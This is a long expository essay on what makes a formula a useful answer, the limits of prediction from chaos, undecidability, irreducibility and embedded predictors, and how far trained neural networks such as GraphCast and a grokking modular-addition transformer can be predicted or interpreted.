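The mathematician Herbert Wilf (1982), in *What is an Answer?*, made usefulness the test. His subject was counting problems, such as how many ways n guests can collect their hats so that nobody gets their own. He began by offering a formula that "answers" every such problem. If S is the set of things to be counted, then the number of things in S is

f(n) = Σ 1

where the sum runs over all the members of S. In other words, list them all and add 1 for each. It is Russell's trick in miniature, a correct formula that only restates the question.

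Wilf concluded that an expression should be called a formula if evaluating it takes less work than making the list. Count(n) is the effort of calculating f(n) from the formula, and List(n) is the effort of producing all the members of S by the fastest known method. The formula is an effective solution if Count(n)/List(n) approaches zero as n grows. For problems in which f(n) grows faster than any power of n, Wilf also defined a stricter standard, which requires Count(n) to grow no faster than some fixed power of n. The formula for the hat problem meets this stricter standard. It gives the answer as the whole number nearest to n!/e, where n! is 1 × 2 × … × n and e is about 2.718. For ten guests the answer is 1,334,961, which takes a minute to calculate with a calculator, whereas writing out the arrangements would take weeks.

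The definition made it possible to test an old remark, often found in textbooks, that there is no formula for the number of primes up to n. The remark is literally false, because Wilf's trivial sum is a formula, but in his terms it means that nobody has an effective solution, a way to count the primes much faster than listing them. Jeffrey Lagarias and Andrew Odlyzko of Bell Laboratories read a preprint of the article and found one, whose running time grows roughly as the square root of n. Before the article went to press, Wilf added a note at the end calling theirs a true formula.

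He pointed out an awkward consequence of his definition, which is that a formula may stop being an answer when someone invents a faster way of making the list. Klazar (2018), in *What is an answer?*, avoids this by dropping the comparison with listing and requiring instead that the number of steps be at most polynomial in the combined size of the input and the output. Allowing for the size of the output is fair because no method can finish faster than it can write down the answer. Without some definition, a mathematician can't prove that a problem has no formula, or even state clearly what the proof would have to show. *Complexity problems in enumerative combinatorics* (2018) also raises this difficulty.

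### Sundman's series

The Finnish mathematician Karl Sundman, in work published between 1907 and 1912, found an exact general formula for the positions of three bodies, such as the Sun, the Earth and the Moon, moving under one another's gravity. Newton's laws determine this motion, and mathematicians had spent two centuries looking for such a formula, but the one Sundman found saves no work.

Collisions were the main obstacle. When two of the bodies meet, their speed becomes infinite, and a series in powers of the time breaks down. *Exposition of Sundman's Regularization of the Three Body Problem* (Yeomans, 1966) explains how Sundman replaced the time with a new variable that lets the motion continue smoothly through a collision of two bodies. He could then write the positions, and the time itself, as series in powers of the new variable that converge at every future time. The method still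 fails if all three bodies collide at once, but Sundman proved that this can happen only if the system has no overall rotation.

A series converges if adding enough terms brings the total as close as one likes to the right answer, however many terms that takes. According to *Some insights from total collapse* (2008), matching the precision of astronomical measurements with Sundman's series would take about 10^8,000,000 terms, a 1 followed by eight million zeros. *The three-body problem* (2015) gives a figure of only millions of terms, but that is for following one body over an insignificantly short time. The larger figure goes back to the astronomer Belorizky, and Yip, a student who reworked the derivation, obtains it as a lower bound. The calculation compares Sundman's series with 1 + 1/3 + 1/5 + …, which grows so slowly that reaching a total of S takes more than e^(2S − 2.4) terms. A total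 of 10 takes more than 44 million terms, and Sundman's series corresponds to a total of about nine million.

A short program could calculate the series term by term, so the series passes Chaitin's test, which ignores running time, but it fails any test like Wilf's. It also doesn't help anyone understand the motion. Henkel, in *Sur la solution de Sundman du problème des trois corps*, grants its theoretical importance but says it can't provide practical information about how the three bodies behave. To predict where the Moon will be next year, astronomers use other methods, such as applying Newton's laws over many short time steps.

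### Counting parameters

Scientists who fit curves to data often judge simplicity by the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in a formula. Popper's justification was that a simpler hypothesis is one that fewer measurements could refute. A straight line has two parameters, so it can fit any two readings taken at different times, but a third can refute it. A quadratic has three parameters, so refuting it takes a fourth reading.

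It turns out that a single parameter can be enough to fit anything. Mother Jones' *How to draw an elephant using trigonometry* (2018) tells of an equation by Steven Piantadosi that has one adjustable number and fits any set of points, including the outline of an elephant. Boué (2019), in *Real numbers, data science and chaos*, shows step by step how such a formula works:

f(x) = sin²(2^(xτ) arcsin √α)

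The parameter is α, and x is 0 for the first data point, 1 for the second, and so on. The whole number τ, chosen beforehand, sets the accuracy.

The trick is easier to see without the sines. The parameter is just the data written end to end in binary, and the formula extracts them one at a time. If the data are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.75, their binary forms are 0.10, 0.01 and 0.11. Joining the digits gives the parameter 0.100111, or 0.609375 in decimal. Its first two binary digits give back 0.5. Multiplying by 4 moves every digit two places to the left, and dropping the whole-number part leaves 0.0111, which begins with the digits of 0.25. Multiplying by 4 and dropping the whole number again leaves 0.11, or 0.75.

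The sines only make the formula smooth. They come from the rule "next value = 4 × r × (1 − r)", which Boué's formula solves exactly. Frigg and colleagues used the same rule as the law of their fish pond, so a pond that obeyed it perfectly could reproduce any data. The owner would have to set the starting density to enough decimal places and then measure the density every τ weeks. If τ is 8, the densities would match the data to within about 0.025, on a scale from 0 to 1.

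Boué used the formula to produce drawings of animals, small colour pictures of 3,072 numbers each, and a recording of a voice saying "Hello world". Fifty data points at eight bits each need a parameter of 400 bits, or about 120 decimal digits, so the formula does not compress the data. He also fitted 95 daily values of the S&P 500, an index of American share prices, with a parameter of about 230 digits. After the 95th day the formula gives random values within the range of the earlier ones, because the parameter encodes no further data.

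Boué concludes that counting parameters is a doubtful way to measure a model's complexity, and that measures based on compression may be more suitable. Counting parameters makes Boué's formula look simple, but it is complex by program length, because the program must include all 400 bits of the parameter. By Popper's original standard, for which counting parameters is a shortcut, the formula is as far from simple as a hypothesis can be, because no finite set of readings, recorded to a fixed accuracy, could refute the claim that it fits them for some α and τ.

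### What a restriction must do

The class of one-parameter formulae is worthless as a restriction because it can fit any data, even though its members are short and smooth and anyone could have fixed the class in advance. Asking which possible data a class would exclude reveals this flaw. With ten readings at different times, polynomials up to the ninth power exclude nothing, while quadratics exclude almost everything. It is better still if someone could find out in practice that no member of the class fits, as with the 25-day search through short programs.

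The class of formulae should be fixed before anyone looks at the data, because choosing it afterwards is a hidden way of fitting the data. The counting argument shows that fewer than 1 string in 1,024 can be shortened by more than 10 bits in any one language. But a theorist who tries 1,024 different languages and reports the best may be able to find such a saving for nearly every string. She can still make an honest claim if she discloses the search and requires a bigger saving, such as more than 20 bits. Fewer than 1 string in 1,048,576 can be shortened that much in any one language, so fewer than 1 in 1,024 can be shortened that much in at least one of her 1,024 languages.

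A class of formulae can pass both of these checks and still not suit its purpose. Sundman's series is valuable to mathematicians because it shows that the motion of three bodies has a convergent formula for all time, but the compilers of a nautical almanac can't use it. The elementary functions exclude the error function, which is as easy to calculate as a sine. The forward pass of a network that reads handwritten digits counts as a law by Chaitin's standard, because it is far shorter than a table of the network's answers to every possible image. But a limit on program length doesn't guarantee an explanation that a post office clerk can follow when she wants to know why the network read a 1 as a 7.

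## Limits on prediction when state and laws are known

Sundman's series is an exact formula, but nobody can use it to forecast anything. Some scientists and philosophers make the stronger claim that certain systems are unpredictable in principle, even for someone who has the right law. Four arguments support such claims, and each depends on a different detail that the word "predictable" leaves unspecified. Chaos makes predictions fail when measurements are slightly wrong. Undecidability concerns questions without a deadline, such as whether a system will ever reach some state. Computational irreducibility concerns how much computation a prediction requires. The last argument concerns predictors that belong to the system, which may change the outcome by announcing their predictions.

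### Chaos

The fish pond's law is chaotic, although its densities have an exact formula, the one behind Boué's drawings of animals. Write the density x as the square of the sine of some angle θ. Next week's density is then

4x(1 − x) = 4 sin²θ cos²θ = sin²(2θ)

so the law simply doubles the angle every week. After n weeks the density is

xₙ = sin²(2ⁿ arcsin √x₀)

Doubling the angle also doubles any error in it. The table follows two ponds whose starting densities differ by a ten-billionth.

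| Week | First pond | Second pond | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.2000000001 | 0.0000000001 |
| 10 | 0.148 | 0.148 | 0.00000009 |
| 20 | 0.820 | 0.820 | 0.0001 |
| 30 | 0.320 | 0.203 | 0.117 |
| 33 | 0.990 | 0.317 | 0.673 |

An owner who measured the density to ten decimal places would have excellent forecasts for five months and worthless ones after eight. Xu and colleagues call the average time for which forecasts stay accurate enough the predictable time horizon. Valadão, Aurell and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effects in Turbulence*, give the usual formula for it:

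T ≈ (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀)

Here δ₀ is the initial error, Δ is the largest tolerable error, and λ is the Lyapunov exponent, the average rate at which small errors grow. For the pond, λ is ln 2, or about 0.693. An error of 10⁻¹⁰ therefore grows to the size of the whole range in about 23.03/0.693 = 33 weeks. The formula is exact only for tiny errors, but the table shows that it works well enough here.

Each additional decimal place of measurement extends the horizon by 3.3 weeks. Predicting the density on any given date takes only finite precision, but the precision needed grows without limit as the date gets later. The exact formula doesn't extend the horizon, because it doubles the error as often as the law does. However, it does provide a shortcut when the starting density is known exactly, even though the law is chaotic. If the owner could set the density to precisely 0.2, a computer could find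 the density a million weeks later by working out one angle to a little over 300,000 decimal places, multiplying it by 2^1,000,000 and taking a sine. Running the law week by week would take a million long multiplications.

*Chaos at fifty*, in Physics Today, points out that nobody knows the state of a real pond exactly. According to the article, physicists tacitly assumed until the nineteenth century that approximate knowledge of the present gives approximate knowledge of the future. The article credits Lorenz with showing in 1963 that deterministic predictability was an illusion. Ruelle (2014) objected in a letter of reply, *Early chaos theory*, that scientists had understood the growth of errors for more than a century, and cited an essay on chance by Henri Poincaré.

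### The weather's horizon

In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz proposed that the weather is even less predictable than a system like the pond. He thought that its horizon is finite and, in a sentence that Valadão and colleagues quote, "cannot be lengthened by reducing the amplitude of the initial error". That contradicts the formula above, in which a smaller error always gives a longer horizon. Palmer, Döring and Seregin argue in *The real butterfly effect* (2014) that this is what Lorenz meant by "the butterfly effect", and that people have confused it with ordinary chaos.

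The proposal depends on the atmosphere having eddies of many sizes. Errors spread from small eddies to large ones, and they grow faster in the small ones. Valadão and colleagues give an eddy's turnover time as proportional to its size to the power 2/3, so an eddy half as large turns over in 63% of the time. Suppose, to keep things simple, that an error takes one turnover time to spread to eddies twice as large. If the largest eddies turn over in time T, an error that begins in infinitely small eddies reaches the largest after

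T × (1 + 0.63 + 0.40 + 0.25 + …) = 2.7 T

The sum is finite even though it has infinitely many terms. A forecaster who already measures every eddy down to a thousandth of the size of the largest would extend the forecast by only 1% by measuring all the smaller ones.

In a real fluid, viscosity smooths out the smallest eddies, and for errors below that level the ordinary formula applies again, so better measurements would still lengthen the forecast in principle. But for a wind of ten metres a second and eddies a kilometre across, Valadão and colleagues estimate that gaining another 100 seconds of forecast would take about 13,700 additional decimal places of precision. They also note that the random motion of molecules matters for errors that small, so the extra digits would soon become meaningless.

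*A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows* gives the main objection to Lorenz's model, which is that he used an equation for two-dimensional flow but emphasised results for a type of turbulence that doesn't suit that equation. The familiar two-week limit doesn't come from his model. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace it to 1966 work by Jule Charney and colleagues, who reported that errors in an early computer model of the atmosphere doubled every five days. Later simulations have put the limit for a single forecast at between 15 days and a little over 20.

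Vonich and Hakim tested the limit with GraphCast, a neural network that Google DeepMind trained on past weather. GraphCast takes the state of the atmosphere at two moments six hours apart and outputs the state six hours after the second. It makes longer forecasts by using its own outputs as inputs. Vonich and Hakim started from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather from observations, and asked whether slightly different starting states would have led to better forecasts. Because they knew what weather had followed, they could measure each forecast's error, adjust the starting state to reduce it, and repeat this many times.

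Vonich and Hakim adjusted the starting conditions of weather forecasts to fit the weather that followed. Across 732 starting times in 2020, this reduced the average error after ten days by 86%. The reduction was always at least 77%. For 61 of the starting times, they adjusted the starting conditions to fit 32 days of weather. These forecasts were useful by the customary standard for 27.5 days and were still measurably better than the unadjusted ones on day 33. Vonich and Hakim concluded that large-scale weather is probably predictable for at least a month, and that small-scale errors may have only a weak effect on it.

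No forecaster could have found these starting states at the time, because finding them requires data on the weather that followed. The fish pond can reproduce any data if its owner chooses the starting density precisely enough. GraphCast is also chaotic, with small errors doubling about once a day, so its adjusted starting states may partly encode the later weather. The encoding can't be as complete as Boué's, since the starting state has only about 1.6% as many numbers as the month of weather it had to match. But neighbouring numbers on a weather map are very similar, so the fit is less impressive than this count suggests. Vonich and Hakim also gave the adjusted starting states to Pangu-Weather, which has a different design. Four days into the forecast, the adjustments had reduced GraphCast's error by 62% but Pangu-Weather's by only 21%, which suggests that much of the improvement came from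 compensating for GraphCast's own faults.

In their next paper, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) left the starting state unchanged and adjusted some of GraphCast's weights instead. Over ten days this reduced the error by 76%, compared with 79% for adjusting the starting state. Using a separate set of weight corrections for each day reduced it by 87%. If changing the model's laws fits the record about as well as changing the state, a good fit doesn't show that the new state is closer to the truth. They say that they can't tell where meaningful correction ends and overfitting begins, and that this makes their earlier interpretation of the 30-day result less certain.

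Networks like GraphCast may also be a poor guide to how quickly errors grow in the real atmosphere. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) found that such networks lack the rapid early growth of very small errors that physics-based models show. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) reports the same shortcoming in four newer networks. Hassanzadeh and colleagues attribute it to the training data, which leave out small and fast motions. They checked this on a toy system of equations with slow and fast variables, whose true behaviour they knew. When they trained a network only on the slow variables, at widely spaced times, its errors grew about eight times more slowly than those in the true system. Slow error growth in a network is therefore weak evidence that the weather itself is predictable.

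In the same experiment, a network trained on all the variables at every time step reproduced the rapid growth of errors, but its forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse. Pangu-Weather's published versions show a similar pattern. The version that advances 24 hours at a time gives skilful forecasts for 9.3 days, while the one that advances an hour at a time gives them for only two days, and its errors grow more like those of a physical model. Hassanzadeh and colleagues think the coarser networks learn the average effect of small motions on large ones without picking up the errors in the small motions.

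### Undecidability

Chaos would not prevent prediction if the state could be measured perfectly. Moore (1990) described a kind of unpredictability that remains even with perfect measurement in *Unpredictability and Undecidability in Dynamical Systems*. He showed that a single particle moving in three dimensions, under suitable forces, can be equivalent to a Turing machine.

A Turing machine is an idealised computer with an endless tape, divided into cells that each hold a symbol. A head reads one cell at a time. A finite table of rules specifies what the head writes, which way it moves, and which internal state it enters next, depending on the symbol it reads and its current state.

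Two numbers can encode everything on the tape. If the cells to the left of the head, reading outwards from it, contain 0, 1 and 1, and the cell under the head and the two to its right contain 1, 0 and 1, the numbers are x = 0.011 and y = 0.101. Multiplying y by 10 gives 1.01, and the whole-number part, 1, is the symbol under the head. If the rule is to write 0 and move right, the new y is the part after the decimal point, 0.01. The new x is (0 + 0.011)/10 = 0.0011, because the 0 that the head has just written is now the nearest cell on its left.

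Each step of the program thus moves a point (x, y) from one place in a square to another. Each internal state has its own square, and the program stops if and only if the point lands in the square for "stop". Turing's result about programs that run for ever implies that no algorithm can decide, for every starting point, whether the point will ever land in that square. The same limit applies to Moore's particle, and he concluded that virtually any question about its long-term motion is undecidable. A lecturer on Complexity Explorer, the Santa Fe Institute's site for online courses, calls this worse than chaos because the unpredictability doesn't depend on errors in the initial state.

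This limit applies only to some questions. Anyone who wants to know where the point will be after a million steps can apply the rules a million times. But applying the rules may never settle whether the point will ever reach the square, since a point that has not reached it after any given number of steps may still reach it later. Particular cases can be easy. For example, if none of a program's rules lead to the stopping state, the program will never stop. But no single method works for all cases.

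The construction also requires infinitely precise positions. The hundredth digit of y stands for the hundredth cell of the tape, so a tiny jolt to the particle would change the program's memory. Quanta Magazine (2025) reports that physicists are connecting undecidable mathematical systems with a growing number of physical ones, and quotes the physicist David Wolpert calling the resulting limits "inviolable". They are inviolable as mathematics, but Wolpert had complained in *On the Computational Capabilities of Physical Systems* that earlier results of this kind all rely on infinities in systems that nobody could physically build.

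### Irreducibility and coarse descriptions

The physicist Stephen Wolfram drew attention to computationally irreducible processes, for which there is no substantially faster way to find the state after a million steps than to go through all million steps. He suggested that irreducible processes in nature are the reason people find complex systems so hard to model and understand. The fish pond is not computationally irreducible, because its formula gives the state at week one million directly.

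Wolfram's main examples are elementary cellular automata. Each consists of a row of cells containing 0 or 1, and a rule that sets every cell's next value from its present value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible patterns, and a rule assigns 0 or 1 to each pattern, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules, which Wolfram numbered from 0 to 255. An observer can read every cell exactly, so there is no measurement error. Some rules soon settle into a fixed or repeating pattern, but others produce patterns that look random. Wolfram conjectured that most of the rules that behave in complicated ways are irreducible.

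Israeli and Goldenfeld replied in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004) that physicists rarely want to know the state of every cell. They looked for ways to group neighbouring cells into blocks, give each block a simpler label, and find a new rule for the labels. Running the original automaton and then labelling the blocks must give the same result as labelling the blocks first and then running the new rule.

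Rule 146 is a cellular automaton in which a cell becomes 1 if it and both its neighbours are 1, or if it is 0 and exactly one neighbour is 1. The resulting pattern looks random. Suppose the cells are grouped in threes, and a group is labelled 1 if all three cells are 1 and 0 otherwise. Three 1s in a row can only come from five in a row one step earlier, which can only come from seven, which can only come from nine. After three steps, then, a group is labelled 1 only if it and both neighbouring groups were labelled 1 before. This is rule 128, one of the simplest rules, and it makes some forecasts possible without running the automaton. For example, a run of 999 ones loses one cell at each end on every step, so 799 will remain after 100 steps. The coarse rule gives no information about the random-looking parts of the pattern.

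Israeli and Goldenfeld found coarse versions of 240 of the 256 elementary cellular automaton rules. This doesn't mean that all 240 are predictable, because a coarse version can be as hard to predict as the original. They call a system predictable only if it, or some coarse version of it, has a computational shortcut. They couldn't find a coarse version of any of the other 16 rules, which include rule 30, a standard example of random-looking behaviour. They didn't know whether this was due to limited computing power or a deeper reason.

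There is much less evidence that coarse descriptions make irreducible systems predictable than the figure of 240 suggests. Rule 110 was the only elementary rule that Israeli and Goldenfeld knew to be irreducible. It can simulate any computer, so a general shortcut for it would be a shortcut for every computation. They found a predictable coarse version of it, which labels a block of five cells 1 if the block is 01010 and 0 otherwise. Rule 110 never generates that sequence, so every label stays 0 after the first step. The forecast is correct, but it predicts only that one sequence of five cells will not appear. *Prediction* (2010) therefore goes too far in claiming that rule 110 becomes "relatively simple and predictable" under a suitable coarse description. Rule 146 has a more informative coarse version, but nobody had proved that rule 146 is irreducible. Israeli and Goldenfeld also constructed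 an automaton that is irreducible and has a more informative coarse version. It runs rules 110 and 128 side by side in the same cells, and the coarse version ignores the half that follows rule 110.

Their general point still holds, because irreducibility rules out a shortcut to predicting the full state but may leave shortcuts to predicting parts of it. *Prediction* gives the example of the air in an office. Each of its roughly 10²⁵ molecules becomes unpredictable after a few collisions, but the pressure on the window is easy to forecast. The weather networks that left out small motions and forecast the large ones better are another example, less artificial than rule 110. Each system has to be checked separately for a useful coarse description, and the search for one for rule 30 had failed.

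### Predictors inside the system

Suppose a computer has to display a forecast of whether a lamp will be on or off a second later. The lamp has a sensor that reads the computer's screen, and it switches off if the screen shows "on" and switches on if the screen shows "off". The forecast will be wrong even if the computer is infinitely fast and is given the exact state and laws of everything in the room.

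Nothing in the room is random, so a person next door who knows the computer's program can work out what the screen will show and infer that the lamp will do the opposite. She is an external predictor, meaning that her forecast has no effect on the system, whereas the computer is an embedded predictor, whose forecast is one of the causes of the outcome. If she walks in and shows her forecast to the sensor, she becomes embedded too. Laplace's intelligence observed the universe from outside, so a device like the lamp could not make its forecasts wrong.

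The contrary lamp defeats every forecast because it has only two settings and reverses them. A reaction to a forecast doesn't always make the forecast wrong, and embedded prediction is impossible only when every possible forecast would become false once published. If a dimmer replaces the switch and sets the brightness to 1 minus the forecast brightness, a forecast of 0.8 gives a brightness of 0.2, which is wrong, but a forecast of 0.5 gives 0.5. Similarly, if a published forecast p of election turnout leads to an actual turnout of 0.9 − 0.5p, a forecast of 60% will come true.

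Wolpert's result is more general, since it also covers computers that are isolated from what they predict. He proved that no physical computer can correctly predict the future of every system outside itself. His argument, simplified here, is a version of the liar paradox with two computers. Suppose neither computer ever makes a mistake, and the first predicts whether the second will answer "yes", while the second predicts whether the first will answer "no". If the first answers "yes", the second must answer "yes" as well, and then the first must have answered "no". If the first answers "no", the second must answer "no", and then the first must have answered "yes". Both cases are contradictory, so at least one computer makes a mistake.

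The proof doesn't depend on chaos, infinite systems or limits on speed. It holds even if someone gives the computer the right answer in advance, and Wolpert extends it to recalling the past, observing and controlling. It assumes that the universe could contain a second computer as powerful as the first, which Wolpert thinks is true of any computer people will ever build. The proof shows that no computer is right about everything, but a computer could still always be right about tides and eclipses. It gives no reason to expect mistakes about a particular system unless that system is built like the second computer or the lamp.

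### Which limits apply to neural networks

A single forward pass takes a fixed number of arithmetic steps, so undecidability doesn't apply to it. Questions about all of a network's possible inputs are also decidable if there are finitely many of them. To find out whether a network that reads handwritten digits ever labels an image as a 7 when a certain unit is off, one could try every image. But with 784 pixels and 256 levels of brightness, there are about 10^1,888 images, far too many to try in practice.

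Prediction can be harder when a network runs in a loop, as when a language model writes notes, reads them back and continues until it signals that it has finished. Such a loop can act as a universal computer if the network can carry out the rules of a suitable Turing machine, which fit in a table with a few dozen entries. If its notes can also grow without limit, no algorithm can decide for every starting text whether the loop will ever end or print a particular word. Real computers have finite memory, so a deterministic loop on one must eventually stop or return to an earlier state and repeat itself. An algorithm can therefore decide the question, but even 1,000 bits of memory have about 10^301 possible states, and the loop might pass through a large share of them first.

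Chaos makes little difference to someone who holds the weights, unless small differences get in through rounding. A single forward pass has only so many layers in which to amplify them, but a loop has no such limit. In GraphCast, where errors double about once a day, a difference in the seventh digit would take a little over three weeks to reach full size. Vonich and Hakim had to switch to more precise arithmetic when they fitted more than two weeks of weather. (Training is also a long loop, and small differences can grow there too.)

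Nobody has shown that running a trained network is the only way to find its output, though Wolfram has extended his idea of irreducibility to machine learning. For many purposes irreducibility wouldn't matter, because running the network is quick. It would matter a lot to someone who wants to know what the network will do on billions of inputs, or who needs an answer before it is safe to run the network. A coarse forecast would be enough for them, for example that the network will never reveal a password, and irreducibility doesn't settle whether such a forecast is possible.

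A language model can also behave like the contrary lamp. Suppose someone instructs it to read a forecast of its next answer, "yes" or "no", and give the other one. If it follows the instruction, any forecast in its input will be wrong. A researcher can still know the answer in advance by running a copy on the same input, including the forecast, and keeping the result out of the original model's input.

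## Whether trained networks have explanations people can understand

Running a copy of a network predicts its answer but doesn't explain it. People who want an explanation ask whether the network is interpretable, and they often disagree because they mean different things by the word. Some mean that a person can work through the network's calculation by hand. Others mean that its output has a scientific explanation, whether or not anyone can follow it. Researchers who study the insides of networks usually mean that training has produced an algorithm people can understand. A network can be interpretable in one sense but not the others.

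### Working through the calculation

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, complained that papers kept calling models interpretable although the word had "no formal technical meaning". One meaning he proposed is simulatability. A model is simulatable if a person, given the input and the model's parameters, can work through every calculation in a reasonable time to reach the output. He admitted that "reasonable" is subjective, but he thought the limits of human ability would keep disagreement within a few orders of magnitude.

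Simulatability depends on a model's size, not its type. Lipton concluded that decision trees, lists of rules and linear formulae are not inherently interpretable, since a big enough one is harder to work through than a compact neural network. He also noted that producing one output can take far less work than the size of the whole model suggests. In Aytekin's decision trees, for example, each input follows only one of the many branches.

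### Explanations that nobody understands

Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, argue that every neural network is already explainable, however complex it is. They apply four standard philosophical accounts of explanation to an example, an 18-layer network that sorts mammograms into four grades of breast density, a risk factor for cancer. In clinical use, the network's grades matched those of experts 90% of the time.

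On the oldest of these, the deductive-nomological account, to explain an event is to deduce it from a law and some facts. The network's weights serve as the law and the brightness of each pixel as the facts. Together with the rule that the network picks the most probable grade, they entail that it grades this mammogram "dense". On the inductive-statistical account, to explain an event is to show that it was probable, and the training procedure and the 41,479 training images make it probable that the grades are accurate. Of the other two accounts, the causal-mechanical requires a description of the causes, and the new mechanist requires a description of the parts and what they do. A description of signals passing from layer to layer meets both requirements.

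Complexity doesn't invalidate any of these explanations. If you replace one law in a valid deduction with a hundred laws that jointly entail it, the conclusion still follows, but fewer people can understand the deduction. Erasmus and colleagues therefore say that complexity reduces understanding but does not reduce explainability. They define interpretation as turning one explanation into another that is easier to understand.

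Some philosophers object that an explanation has to suit its audience, so a list of millions of weights explains nothing to a radiologist. Erasmus and colleagues reply that understanding something requires having an explanation of it, but that a person can have an explanation without understanding it, as students often do. They accept that their view allows many bad explanations. The dispute is partly about the meaning of "explanation". If Erasmus and colleagues are right, every network is explainable, so a hospital that asks for an explainable system hasn't ruled any out. The hospital presumably wants an explanation that its staff can understand, and no philosophical account of explanation guarantees that one exists.

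### The optimists' principle

Mechanistic interpretability researchers hope to find explanations that people can understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define the field as the search for explanations that are model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable. A model-level explanation is about the network itself, not the software around it, such as a chatbot's search tools or its method of choosing words from the network's scores. An ontic explanation refers to things that are really in the network, unlike a rule of thumb that may help someone guess the output but doesn't correspond to anything inside. A causal-mechanistic explanation follows an unbroken chain of causes from input to output, rather than just reporting a correlation or saying what a part is for. A falsifiable explanation makes predictions that a test could contradict.

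Ayonrinde and Jaburi also want explanations to be faithful to the steps a network takes to reach its output. They call an explanation explanatorily faithful to the extent that the intermediate values it gives match the network's activations at each layer. For example, if one program calculates 2 × 5 by multiplying and another by adding 2 five times, a description of the first will give the right outputs for the second but be wrong about how the second works.

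This definition doesn't require that a person can understand the explanation, and a complete trace satisfies it. The field therefore needs a further assumption, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. It states that humans can understand everything (in its strong form) or most things (in its weak form) important to the behaviour of an intelligence "within some explanatory complexity class". They picture a machine's concepts and people's concepts as two overlapping sets. People could learn some of the machine's concepts outside the overlap with effort or a good teacher. Any that nobody could translate into human terms are "alien concepts", and the principle implies that few or none of these matter to the machine's behaviour.

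One argument for this view is that a network that does well on new inputs must have picked up regularities in its training data, and regularities make shorter descriptions possible. This is a reason to expect structure inside the network, but not to expect that people can understand it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves point out that compressing a file doesn't obviously make it easier to understand.

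Another argument uses an analogy with computers, taken from the physicist David Deutsch. Universal computers can simulate one another, so perhaps a person with enough time, notes and tools could understand anything another intelligence understands. But a person with enough time and paper could also simulate a large network by writing out every step of its computation, and still not know why it works. The step from simulating to understanding therefore still needs justification.

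Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that they don't argue that the principle is true. They argue instead that the field depends on it, because if alien concepts drive most of what networks do, researchers can't explain networks to anyone. That is a good reason to test the principle, but it isn't evidence for it. They call it a conjecture because it is unproven and because some of its terms, including "explanatory complexity class" and "most", still need definitions. The definition of the class matters a great deal because the principle would be trivial if the class contained exactly the intelligences whose workings humans can understand.

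### A network that adds on a circle

The best evidence for optimism comes from networks small enough for researchers to analyse in detail. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied a network that does modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 = 2. The network added numbers on a 113-hour clock, where 100 + 50 = 37. It was a transformer, the design behind most language models, with a single layer. The researchers trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon got all of those right and most of the others wrong, as if it had memorised a table. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it began to get nearly all the other pairs right too, a delayed jump that researchers call grokking.

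The network had learned an algorithm that uses trigonometry. It places each number a on a circle, at the angle wa, and stores the cosine and sine of that angle. Here w is 2πk/113, and k, the frequency, is how many times the numbers 0 to 112 wind round the circle. Adding two numbers then means adding two angles, which one can do with school identities:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

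sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

For every possible answer c, the network then computes a score:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

At a single frequency, the score is 1 if c is the right answer and lower otherwise, but some wrong answers score almost as well. At frequency 14, an answer that is too large by 8 is off by 112/113 of a turn, almost a full circle, so it scores 0.998. The network avoids this problem by adding the scores at five frequencies, 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If they all count equally, the right answer totals 5 and the answer that is 8 too large totals 1.40.

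Nanda and colleagues found several kinds of evidence for this account. The activations rise and fall periodically as the inputs change. The weights that turn the last hidden layer into scores consist almost entirely of ten patterns, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. When the researchers measured how much the hidden units contributed to each pattern, the formulae cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)) accounted for 93% to 98% of the variation.

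They also changed the network to test whether it depends on these parts. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores made the network much worse, while removing everything except those five cut its loss (a measure of error) by 70%. Deleting only the ten patterns from the hidden layer's output raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 that results from giving all 113 answers equal odds.

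Because the researchers knew the algorithm, they could track its five frequencies from the start of training. They found that the algorithm formed between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, while the network was still failing on unfamiliar pairs. The network's answers for those pairs improved only afterwards, as training removed the memorised answers. Someone watching only the answers would have thought that the network learned the method all at once, and thousands of passes later than it did.

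This network isn't interpretable in Lipton's sense. The steps after the attention stage (where the transformer brings its two inputs together) take about 145,000 multiplications for a single sum. A person who spent ten seconds on each would need about 400 hours. Yet someone who knows some trigonometry can learn the algorithm in an afternoon. Nanda and colleagues caution that the analysis took a lot of manual effort, and that larger models work on much harder problems using more and bigger circuits (parts of a network that carry out a particular task).

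### Later corrections

Later researchers questioned how the network gets from two points on a circle to their sum. Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, argued that some networks multiply cosines and sines as described above, which they called the clock, while others use a method they called the pizza. A pizza network adds the two points as if they were arrows from the centre of the circle:

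cos(wa) + cos(wb) = 2 cos(w(a − b)/2) cos(w(a + b)/2)

The sines add in the same way. On an ordinary clock face, the arrows to 9 and 5 add up to an arrow towards 7, halfway between them, and doubling 7 gives 14, or 2 o'clock. This is simpler for a network because it doesn't have to multiply activations. But the new arrow gets shorter as the two numbers get further apart. The arrows to 9 and 3 cancel, so the network has to rely on other frequencies for such pairs.

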